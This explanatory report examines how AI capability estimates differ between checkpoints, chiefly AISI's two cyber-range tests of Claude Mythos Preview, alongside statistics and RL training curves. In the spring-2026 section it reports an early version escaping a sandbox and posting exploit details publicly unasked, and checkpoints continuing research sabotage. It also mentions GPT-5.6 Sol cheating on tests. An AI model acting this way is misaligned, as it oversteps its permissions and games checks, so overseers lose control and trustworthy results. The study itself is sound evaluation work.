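# Capability gains between versions of the same AI model, and what outside testers find that developers do not

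## How a model changes before release, and who tests it when

A large language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. Engineers save copies during training, called checkpoints or snapshots, and a test result applies to the copy that was tested. Customers may get a later copy, or the same copy with different safety filters.

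This matters to people who forecast AI progress by drawing trend lines through test results, and to people who decide whether a model is safe to release. In spring 2026, for example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) received a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview after it had already published its tests of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports stronger cyberattack results from the newer checkpoint.

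### From pretraining to a release candidate

Developers build a model in stages that overlap a good deal. In pretraining, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model acquires broad knowledge by learning to predict text. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications. Much of the testing therefore happens while the weights are still changing.

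Bengio and colleagues also found that since January 2025, gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. Earlier gains came mostly from bigger models and more pretraining. If that is right, two checkpoints from the same stretch of post-training may differ in ability as well as tone.

Post-training also teaches a model to refuse some requests, which can hide what it is able to do. If a model declines to help grow a dangerous virus, testers cannot tell whether it could have helped. Developers therefore keep a helpful-only version, which lacks the refusals, for measuring ability. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and on a helpful-only version, and its *System Card* (2026) reports the highest score from any of them. Sessions with human experts take longer, so Anthropic ran those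 on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot. It argued from the automated scores that this version was about as capable as the released model.

The helpful-only version is meant to show the most a model can do, but it seems it can be slightly less capable than the released model. In its *System Card* (2026) for two later products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic suspected that the helpful-only version used in its expert biology sessions had somewhat more pronounced weaknesses than the model it was releasing, and slightly lowered its confidence.

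Towards the end of development, the developer picks release candidates, the checkpoints it is considering for release. Anthropic bases its final judgement of risk on the candidates' abilities and the trend across earlier checkpoints.

### The order of events, and why a model has several dates

A developer's staff usually get a model first. Early signs in Mythos Preview's training were strong enough that Anthropic held its first 24-hour review before wide internal use, to check that the model would not damage the company's systems. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026.

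External evaluators (organisations other than the developer) get involved around this time or later. The three most relevant here are AISI, METR and Epoch AI. AISI, a government organisation founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 leading systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how well AI systems work on their own. Epoch AI is a research group that gathers benchmark results and follows trends in the field. Unlike the other two, it is cited here mainly for its analysis of other people's scores. AISI and METR both tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

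Outside testers rarely get much time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that outsiders often have only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model; according to a voluntary standard in the field, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. METR had 10 business days of access to Mythos 5.1, but a full run of METR's best-known test takes at least one to two weeks, according to the organisation's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. So testers who need two weeks can hardly wait for a checkpoint that the developer finishes a few days before launch.

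Then comes the release itself, usually with a system card, the developer's report on its tests of the model. Outsiders often publish last. METR waits until a model is public and until it has an estimate it can stand behind. AISI's first results on Mythos Preview, in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also followed the announcement. For this one model the sequence in 2026 looked like this:

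| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff begin using an early version | 24 February |
| Anthropic announces the model for selected partners and publishes the system card | 7 April |
| AISI publishes its first evaluation | April |
| METR adds a result for "Claude Mythos Preview (early)" | 8 May |
| AISI publishes results for a newer checkpoint | May |

Readers can't tell from any of these dates when training produced the weights in question, and the choice of date affects where the model appears on a chart of AI progress. Using 24 February instead of 7 April places it six weeks earlier. AISI had estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the trend rises about 23% in six weeks, so the same test result would be that much higher relative to the trend line. This difference is modest compared with the uncertainty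 of the measurements, but it comes entirely from the choice of date.

Outside testing has also begun to take place independently of any single release. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to results from models that the company had not released, and published its findings on 5 November.

### Four things that people call a capability gain

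When somebody reports that a model "got better", the weights may have changed or they may not have.

Further training changes a model's weights while its name stays the same. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint is an example, and it is the one Anthropic rolled out to its partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A checkpoint that reaches testers after an announcement may have finished training before the announcement.

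A developer can also sell an update under the same product name. Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it had "upgraded" the two products. It is hard for outsiders to tell from a version number how much has changed. The company had called the 5.1 versions configurations of a *new* large language model, so a small change in the number can accompany a large change in training. Products with different names can also share a model. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 identical weights but different safeguards. Help Net Security reported that when Fable 5.2's safeguards block a hacking request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. A test of Fable 5.2's hacking ability would therefore partly measure Opus 4.8's.

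Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability without changing its weights, for instance with better prompts, a larger token budget (the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt) or a better scaffold (the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated tries). On one of Anthropic's programming tests, Claude Opus 4.6 made a piece of code run 190 times faster with the standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did on a test and what the same weights can do.

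Successors are different models, and they do not always bring a large gain in capability. Claude Mythos 5, which followed Mythos Preview on 9 June 2026, improved only modestly on cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

Judging two common claims requires keeping these apart. One is that models gain much ability in the weeks after release. Good evidence for it would compare checkpoints from before and after the release date, using the same elicitation for both. A newspaper reader could mistake a late publication about an old checkpoint for such evidence. AISI concluded that later iterations of one model can meaningfully change its estimates, but this does not show when the training took place.

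The other claim is that outsiders notice gains before developers expect them. Supporting this claim requires both a high score from an outside tester and evidence of what the developer expected, and when. Such evidence is harder to find than a score.

### How testers measure ability, and where the measures run out

Every test eventually becomes so easy for strong models that testers can no longer use it to tell them apart. Testers call this saturation, and it affects each of the main measures differently.

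The simplest measure is the success rate over repeated attempts, since a model may fail a task once and succeed on the next try. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, or 30%. With so few attempts, a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to about 65%. An attacker who can try again will care instead about the chance of at least one success, which is 97% over ten tries if the true rate is 30%. Saturation here means a success rate close to 100%. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks in AISI's set of shorter, self-contained cyber tests, so a better model could hardly improve on that result.

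The simulated company network is a cyber range, a practice environment in which a model must carry out an attack of many steps. This one, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Counting steps gives credit for partial progress that a completion rate would miss. In AISI's first evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, half the total, but never finished, so its completion rate would have been zero. The steps may not be equally hard, however. A range saturates once strong models routinely reach the last step. AISI expects this to happen to ranges without defences, and this one had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

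A time horizon summarizes a model's successes and failures on many tasks as a length of time. Testers first establish how long each task takes a human expert. They then fit a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and find the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80%. In AISI's example, Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The model itself may take more or less time than the expert. It can also fail tasks shorter than its horizon and complete longer ones. METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at around 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

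Test results also depend on the set of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, though the model was the same. Such a rise belongs to none of the four kinds of gain, because only the test changed.

Saturation makes time horizons hard to estimate, because the method relies on failed tasks to show where a model's success rate falls. METR regards its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, and only five of its 228 tasks are that long, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* notes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that the interval around METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 stretched from 5 hours to 66. Choices in the analysis also start to affect the estimates more. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on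 time horizon results* (2026), correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated. AISI keeps its horizons measurable by limiting models to 2.5 million tokens, and accepts that this understates what they can do.

The last measure is an index that merges benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, on a scale that places Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

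score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model at 145 should score 48% and a model at 150 should score 72%. A model at 165 should score about 98.4%, and one at 170 about 99.4%. The same five-point gain in capability raises the score by 24 percentage points in the middle of the range but by only one at the top, where ordinary noise would hide the difference.

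An index stays useful longer than any single benchmark because harder tests can take over from easier ones, but it needs a supply of hard tests. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives a toy calculation in which a model's estimate is 161.6, with an uncertainty of 0.75 points. If the model's score is changed to 95%, which is nearly saturated, the estimate becomes 176 and the uncertainty grows to 4 points. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which doesn't match Epoch AI's numbers because it includes internal benchmarks. It reported that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, and its later estimates have lopsided intervals, as one would expect. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 at 161.98, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00, which extends nearly twice as far above the estimate as below it. It put Mythos 5 at 159.46, with an interval from 156.30 to 165.46, so the two models'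 intervals mostly overlap.

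## One model tested twice: Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview twice on the same two cyber ranges in spring 2026, using a different checkpoint each time, and the newer checkpoint did better on both. The better results came out five weeks after Anthropic announced the model, but most of the evidence suggests that the results differed because AISI's first tests used a checkpoint older than the one Anthropic released, not because the model improved after its release.

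### From February to May

Anthropic's staff began using the first of several versions of the model on 24 February. Early versions sometimes acted recklessly. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sealed-off computer and find a way to message the researcher. It did so, then posted details of its exploit on several public websites without being asked. Anthropic adjusted the training at several points with such behaviour in mind, and all the severe incidents it observed came from versions that predated some of its most effective changes. Anthropic therefore did a good deal of post-training between the early versions and the final one, but the changes were aimed at behaviour, so they are weak evidence of how much ability the model gained in the same weeks.

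Testers compared two of the checkpoints by starting each one partway through a task in which it had apparently already begun to sabotage research. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, the earlier checkpoint continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and the later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Outside testers did much of their work during this period. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR evaluated an early version of the model during a limited window in March and put its 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more. METR did not publish the result until May.

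The system card also describes outside tests of "an early snapshot". In an AI research test, the model rediscovered four of the five key insights behind an unpublished piece of machine-learning work, where Opus 4.6 had found two. Anthropic treated the result as a lower bound because the testers had so little time. Another outside group, which the card doesn't name but was probably AISI, tested the snapshot's hacking ability. The model finished a simulated attack on a corporate network that no model had finished before, but failed on a second range that simulates an industrial site. These results match AISI's first report, but the card estimates that the corporate attack would take an expert "over 10 hours", while AISI's estimate is 20.

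Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. It judged the model's hacking skills too dangerous for a general release, so it gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The aim was for them to find and repair flaws in important software. Besides the launch partners, Anthropic gave access to more than 40 organisations that build or maintain such software. AISI published its two reports later in April and on 13 May.

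By mid-May, then, at least five sets of results were in circulation under the name "Claude Mythos Preview":

| Published | Tester | Version tested |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic | Final snapshot, except where the system card notes otherwise |
| 7 April | Outside cyber testers, unnamed | Early snapshot |
| April | AISI | Earlier checkpoint, before deployment |
| 8 May | METR | Early version |
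| 13 May | AISI | Newer checkpoint |

### Ten attempts at each range

In both ranges, the model starts with a foothold inside a small company's network and must get through it on its own. "The Last Ones" is the 32-step corporate attack, and "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the budget it used to measure time horizons, and expected the model would have done better with more. Since neither network had active defenders, the results apply best to small, poorly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

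| Attempts completed | Earlier Mythos checkpoint | Newer Mythos checkpoint | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones" | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| "Cooling Tower" | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The earlier checkpoint completed an average of 22 steps on "The Last Ones". Its three successful attempts completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, a little over half the attack. On "Cooling Tower", it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. AISI cautioned that this failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The same caution should apply to the newer checkpoint's success, because the model may have become better at getting past the IT sections without learning anything new about industrial systems.

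A long chain of steps magnifies small improvements, so a model's completion rate can double when it gets only slightly better at each step. Suppose, as a simplification, that all 32 steps are equally hard and that one failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at each step 96.3% of the time will then finish about 30% of its attempts (0.963³² ≈ 0.30), while one that succeeds 98.4% of the time will finish about 60%. An attacker would care about this difference, but "twice as capable" would be a poor description of it.

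### Which version the partners had

AISI called the second checkpoint "newer" but gave no training date for either. Epoch AI reported in June that the weaker version was an early internal checkpoint and the stronger was the one Anthropic made available to Glasswing participants on 7 April. If so, the participants' model did not improve between April and May, and the public estimate of its ability rose five weeks after release because AISI had now tested the version they had.

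Some of the press reported this as a change in the model. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, wrote that Mythos "appears to have gained new capabilities" only a month after its launch. The Decoder put "New Claude Mythos" in its headline, although it also reported that partners had received this checkpoint too. AISI's remark about later iterations of one model holds for a series of training checkpoints, but readers can easily mistake it for a description of a product that changes while people are using it.

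There is good evidence for one half of Epoch AI's account, that AISI's first tests used a checkpoint from before the release, but weaker evidence for the other half. AISI later called these tests "pre-deployment testing", and the system card, published on the day of the announcement, attributes what seem to be the same results to an early snapshot.

It is less certain that the second checkpoint was exactly the one partners received on 7 April. The main source for this is Epoch AI. The Decoder's report that partners had the checkpoint gives no date, so it would also fit an unannounced update in late April or early May. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, credits "Mythos Preview" with solving both ranges and mentions no change of version. This is weak evidence that there was no update, since the company might not have thought a small one worth mentioning.

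According to Epoch AI, the partners also had the stronger version before AISI did, because AISI received it only after publishing its first report. If so, the case doesn't support the claim that models gain much ability in the weeks after release, because any gains Mythos Preview made between the two checkpoints came before 7 April.

### What ten attempts can prove

It is also possible that the two checkpoints were about equally good and the newer one was lucky. Fisher's exact test is a standard way to check this when the numbers are small. It works like writing the outcome of each of the 20 attempts at "The Last Ones" on a card, nine of them successes, then shuffling the cards and dealing ten to each checkpoint. If the checkpoints are equally good, the real result should be one that this kind of deal would often produce.

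The nine successes can fall among the 20 attempts in 167,960 ways. The newer checkpoint gets six or more successes in 31,060 of these, or 18.5%, and the earlier checkpoint gets six or more in just as many. Luck alone would therefore produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, 37% of the time (two-sided p = 0.37).

For "Cooling Tower" the calculation is short enough to do by hand. There were three successes in 20 attempts, and the chance that all three go to the newer checkpoint is

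10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18 = 0.105

Doubling this to allow for either checkpoint doing better gives a p-value of 0.21. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05, and neither range comes close. With only ten attempts each, it would have been hard to reach that. Against a score of 3 out of 10, even 8 out of 10 gives a p-value of 0.07, so the newer checkpoint would have needed 9.

The two ranges are more convincing together, because both point the same way. To combine them, a stratified exact test shuffles the cards for each range separately, so that the difference in difficulty between the ranges doesn't distort the comparison. It then adds up the newer checkpoint's successes. The newer checkpoint had nine of the twelve. Luck could give it nine or more in four ways: all three successes on "Cooling Tower" and at least six on "The Last Ones", or two and at least seven, or one and at least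 eight, or none and all nine. Adding up the chances gives

0.105 × 0.185 + 0.395 × 0.035 + 0.395 × 0.003 + 0.105 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.034

If the checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would do at least this well about 3.4% of the time. This figure is one-sided, meaning it counts only results that favour the newer checkpoint. That seems reasonable, since one would expect more training to help, but choosing a one-sided test after seeing the results makes the p-value look somewhat better than it should. Counting both directions gives 6.9%.

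The calculation also assumes that only the weights changed between the two rounds. AISI used the same maximum token budget for both, but if it also improved its scaffold between April and May, some of the gain would come from that. Selection probably played some part too, since a second checkpoint that again scored 3 and 0 would have given AISI little to announce and the press even less to report.

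This is moderate evidence of a real improvement, but the size of that improvement is very uncertain. On "The Last Ones" the observed gain is 30 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 60. AISI would have needed between 40 and 50 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between a model that succeeds 30% of the time and one that succeeds 60% of the time. At up to 100 million tokens per attempt, that could take 5 billion tokens per checkpoint on one range.

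### Evidence from other cyber tests

More attempts and different tests would both help. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a cyber index, using a modified form of the method behind the ECI. Most of these benchmarks measure exploit development, the ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack. On this index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months), and the early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5.

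The gap between the two Mythos checkpoints is roughly the same as the gap between the April version and GPT-5.5, or about three or four months of progress at the usual pace. That would be a lot for one stretch of post-training, but the intervals overlap, and the true gap could be much smaller or much larger. Epoch AI wrote that the index "unambiguously" suggests that Mythos Preview was a big jump. This is fair as a comparison with the trend, since even the low end of the interval is 3 months ahead, but it would be too strong for the difference between the two checkpoints.

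The index isn't fully independent of AISI's results either, because AISI's ranges are among the benchmarks that contributed most to the April version's lead. Testers also didn't give both versions all the same tests. Epoch AI has a score for the early version on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark about detecting attacks, and one for the April version on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on a browser's JavaScript engine. Comparing the versions across different tests depends on the index's estimates of how hard each benchmark is.

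One omission has the opposite effect. AISI published how often the newer checkpoint completed "Cooling Tower", but not its average number of steps, which the index needs. Epoch AI therefore had to leave out one of the April version's most impressive results.

The released version was probably better at hacking than the one AISI first tested. This may not be typical of AI models. Mythos Preview was an unusually large improvement on its predecessor, so the differences between its checkpoints may also have been unusually large. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much training separated the two versions, so the case can't be used to calculate a rate of improvement per week. But one case is enough to show that an outside evaluator can test a model before release, publish after release, and describe a weaker model than the one customers have.

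A retest can't show whether outsiders noticed the gain before Anthropic expected it. Anthropic had the stronger checkpoint first, and had already described a "striking leap" in cyber abilities when it announced the model. AISI's second report gave the public new information, but Anthropic probably learned much less from it.

### The argument over hype

The mix-up mattered because people were using these scores to argue about whether Anthropic had exaggerated. Some critics called the restrictions on Mythos Preview overblown, or a publicity move. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* described the model's significance for cybersecurity as "hotly debated" and drew on AISI's April results. Those results were a reasonable source because AISI is independent of Anthropic, but they came from the early checkpoint, while the argument was about the model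 that partners were using.

At the end of April, AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On 5 May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 was "nearly as good" as Mythos, having completed "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos. (AISI's report of 13 May gives GPT-5.5 three completions.) GPT-5.5 had also outperformed Mythos on a range of capture-the-flag tasks, the shorter tests in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities, and Axios concluded that defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

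The comparison was accurate for the checkpoint AISI had tested. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" 3 times to the newer checkpoint's 6, and "Cooling Tower" 0 times to its 3. These are the same counts as for the two Mythos checkpoints, so the p-values are again about 0.37 and 0.21 separately, and 0.034 one-sided for both together. The released Mythos Preview was likely ahead of GPT-5.5 on these ranges, but these results alone don't prove it. Epoch AI similarly noted that the sceptics weren't necessarily wrong, because they were talking about an earlier version.

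Later in May, the opposite confusion arose. In its progress report, Anthropic cited AISI's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to solve both ranges, but did not mention that AISI had tested two checkpoints or that the first had failed on "Cooling Tower". Someone who had followed the story from April could reasonably have concluded that Mythos Preview started out level with GPT-5.5 and then pulled ahead while people were using it. The system card had included the words "an early snapshot" from the start, but in a section on outside testing that few people following the news would have seen.

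Better labels would not have ended the dispute, because people also disagreed for reasons unrelated to checkpoints, such as benchmark saturation. The security company XBOW compared models by their odds of finding a vulnerability, meaning the number found for each one missed. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview scored nearly 11 and GPT-5.5 about 7.5. That is a large lead in odds, but the equivalent success rates are about 92% and 88%, which many readers would call a tie. Epoch AI found that many of the benchmarks first used to compare the two models were close to saturated, and that the gap in exploit development became clear only with newer, harder tests.

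The evidence for a jump in skill is much better for exploiting flaws than for finding them, though people also tended to treat the two as a single skill. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, an impressive total. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

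But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free usage to the effort, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much running them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code, so even with a perfectly labelled checkpoint, testers would have had no good way to check this half of the argument.

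## Training records: how fast ability rises within one run or one product name

Outsiders have two points on Mythos Preview's learning curve and don't know how much training lies between them. Some developers publish test scores for one model at many stages of its training, or for successive updates of one product. Judging by these records, a model's ability can rise a lot within one training run, but the pace usually slows, and some abilities fall while others rise.

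### From 15.6% to 77.9% in one run

The best-known record comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that lets anyone download its models' weights. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pretrained model by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, a program checked the answers, and the training method adjusted the weights to make the better answers more likely.

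On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems for American high-school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps. The rise averaged 0.6 points per 100 steps but was uneven. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and the length of the answers jumped.

The model's weights were nearly the same just before and just after the change, so it probably didn't learn that much mathematics all at once. The old limit may have cut off answers that the model could have finished, in which case part of the jump was an elicitation gap closing. Someone who saw only the scores from steps 8,000 and 8,400 could easily credit all of the gain to 400 steps of training.

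Accounts differ even on the final score. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, a summary from February 2025, gives it as 71.0%. DeepSeek seems to have revised the figure, perhaps because it had first reported an earlier checkpoint.

How much a model improves in a given number of steps depends heavily on the training method. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open project that trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, in a similar way. The model reached 30% on AIME 2024 with the standard method and 50% with several technical changes. Reaching 50% took half as many steps as DeepSeek had needed to get the same base model to 47%.

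### Two updates after release

DeepSeek released R1, a more readable and more broadly useful relative of R1-Zero, in January 2025. It released an update, R1-0528, on 28 May, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. The mathematics, programming and token figures below are DeepSeek's, as VentureBeat reported them. The other figures come from DeepSeek's score table on Microsoft's catalogue page, *DeepSeek R1 0528*.

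| Measure | R1 | R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 70% | 87.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63.5% | 73.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 27.8% |
| Average tokens per AIME question | 12,000 | 23,000 |

DeepSeek kept the model's architecture and put better algorithms and more computing power into post-training. The share of AIME problems the model got wrong fell from 30% to 12.5% in about four months, a large gain for an update with almost the same name. But the model also wrote nearly twice as much per question. DeepSeek's stated limit was 64,000 tokens for all its models, so the January version could have written more. Part of the improvement apparently came from further training that taught the model to write longer answers,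 which cost more for users who pay by the token.

Ai2's *Olmo 3* comes closest to directly testing the claim that models gain much ability in the weeks after release. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, is an American nonprofit that publishes its models' training data and code as well as their weights. It released Olmo 3-Think 32B on 20 November 2025, then resumed the same reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips, repeating the same training problems. It released the result as Olmo 3.1 on 12 December.

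The new version scored at least 5 points higher on AIME, 4 points higher on a set of logic puzzles and 20 points higher on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so 5 points is one or two problems. The gain on IFBench is much more impressive, so a person could support a claim of either fast or slow improvement by choosing which test to cite.

A model can improve a lot in the three weeks after its release if the developer keeps training it. Ai2 extended what it called its best run, so a typical run might have gained less. The copies of Olmo 3 and R1 that people had already downloaded didn't improve.

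### What the early part of a curve predicts

If learning curves had a dependable shape, a developer could test an early checkpoint and work out how good the final one would be. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for such a shape (a GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour). They found that an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, fitted well:

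R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the computing power used so far, and R(C) is the score at that point. R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the value of C at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and a larger B makes the curve steeper.

In their largest run, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the scores for the rest. The fitted ceiling was 64.5%, and the actual scores levelled off near 65%. Fitting a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to the same points would have given an eventual score of 100%.

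This is a good result, but the forecast was easier than it sounds because little of the gain was left to predict. With the fitted values (C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70), the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000.

The same formula shows why the time between two checkpoints is a poor guide to how much they differ. Going from 5,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours brings about 25% of the eventual gain, while going from 95,000 to 100,000 brings about 0.2%.

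The fit also has limits. Khatri and colleagues usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores often behave differently. Some training methods broke down before the curve could level off. Their own first method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and one modelled on DeepSeek's did so after 6,000. They measured scores on problems held back from the training set, so the test closely resembled the training. In runs with small batches of problems, scores on outside benchmarks stopped rising while scores on the held-back problems kept improving.

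The formula also assumes that the setup stays the same. When Khatri and colleagues allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, the model learned more slowly at first, but its fitted ceiling rose from 61% to 64.5%. DeepSeek's change at step 8,200 could likewise have moved its model onto a new curve that the earlier points wouldn't have predicted.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put such forecasts to a harder test by fitting curves to the first 200 steps of two runs and then training to step 350, which nearly doubled the computing power used. The forecasts were accurate for mathematics but much less reliable for programming and planning. Scores on single benchmarks also strayed further from the forecast than the average did, which is a problem for anyone trying to forecast one dangerous ability.

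They also compared the sigmoid with a simpler log-linear curve, in which every doubling of computing power adds the same number of points. Over the first 200 steps, the two curves were often almost impossible to tell apart. After that, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear forecast, while the run trained on mathematics and programming levelled off.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) and Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) report log-linear gains for the companies' own models. Even if these reports are right, gains per week shrink as a run goes on. If each doubling of training adds 5 points and the chips run at a constant speed, the model gains 5 points in the second week, but extending a ten-week run by three weeks adds only about 2.

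In Microsoft AI's training record, scores rose over thousands of steps but sometimes collapsed. Going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse often didn't help, because the damage to the weights had begun many steps before the scores fell. Instead, the team trained a fresh copy of the base model on the failed run's successful answers and continued from there. It used the same method to switch to newer base models partway through, so the single curve on the chart combines scores from several sets of weights.

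### Why small gains look large on long tasks

These curves mostly measure single questions, but people worry more about tasks with many steps, where small gains in reliability multiply. The earlier calculation for AISI's 32-step range treated the steps as independent and equally hard, with one failure ending the attempt. On those assumptions, success rates of 95% and 98% per step give:

0.95³² ≈ 0.19 and 0.98³² ≈ 0.52

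Three extra percentage points of reliability per step raise the chance of finishing from 19% to 52%, and raise the length of task the model finishes half the time from about 14 steps to 34. This may be one reason time horizons can grow quickly while scores on short questions hardly move.

Real steps, however, aren't independent or equally hard. Suppose a model has a 99.9% chance of passing each of 31 steps, and the remaining step is a serious obstacle. A model that gets past the obstacle 31% of the time finishes 30% of its attempts, and one that gets past it 62% of the time finishes 60%. Completion rates alone don't show whether a model has become slightly better at every step or twice as good at one. Counts of where the attempts stopped would help, if there were enough attempts.

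Attempts also differ in reliability, because a good plan or an early misunderstanding can affect everything that follows. If half of a model's attempts start well, with 99% reliability per step, and half start badly, with 91%, the average is still 95%, but the model finishes about 39% of its attempts instead of 19%. A per-step success rate calculated from a completion rate is therefore only a rough illustration.

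Recovering from errors changes the result as much as avoiding them does. If a model fails 5% of steps but notices and repairs 60% of those failures, only 2% of steps end in lasting failure, and its chance of finishing a 32-step task is again 52%. A checkpoint could improve this much without making fewer mistakes.

Training may well produce this kind of improvement. In Microsoft AI's training for software tasks, the model chooses an action, sees the result and can change its plan. Much of the reward depends on whether the finished program passes its tests, so an attempt that goes wrong and recovers can still earn a good reward. R1-Zero also began to check and reconsider its work during training, although nobody had shown it how.

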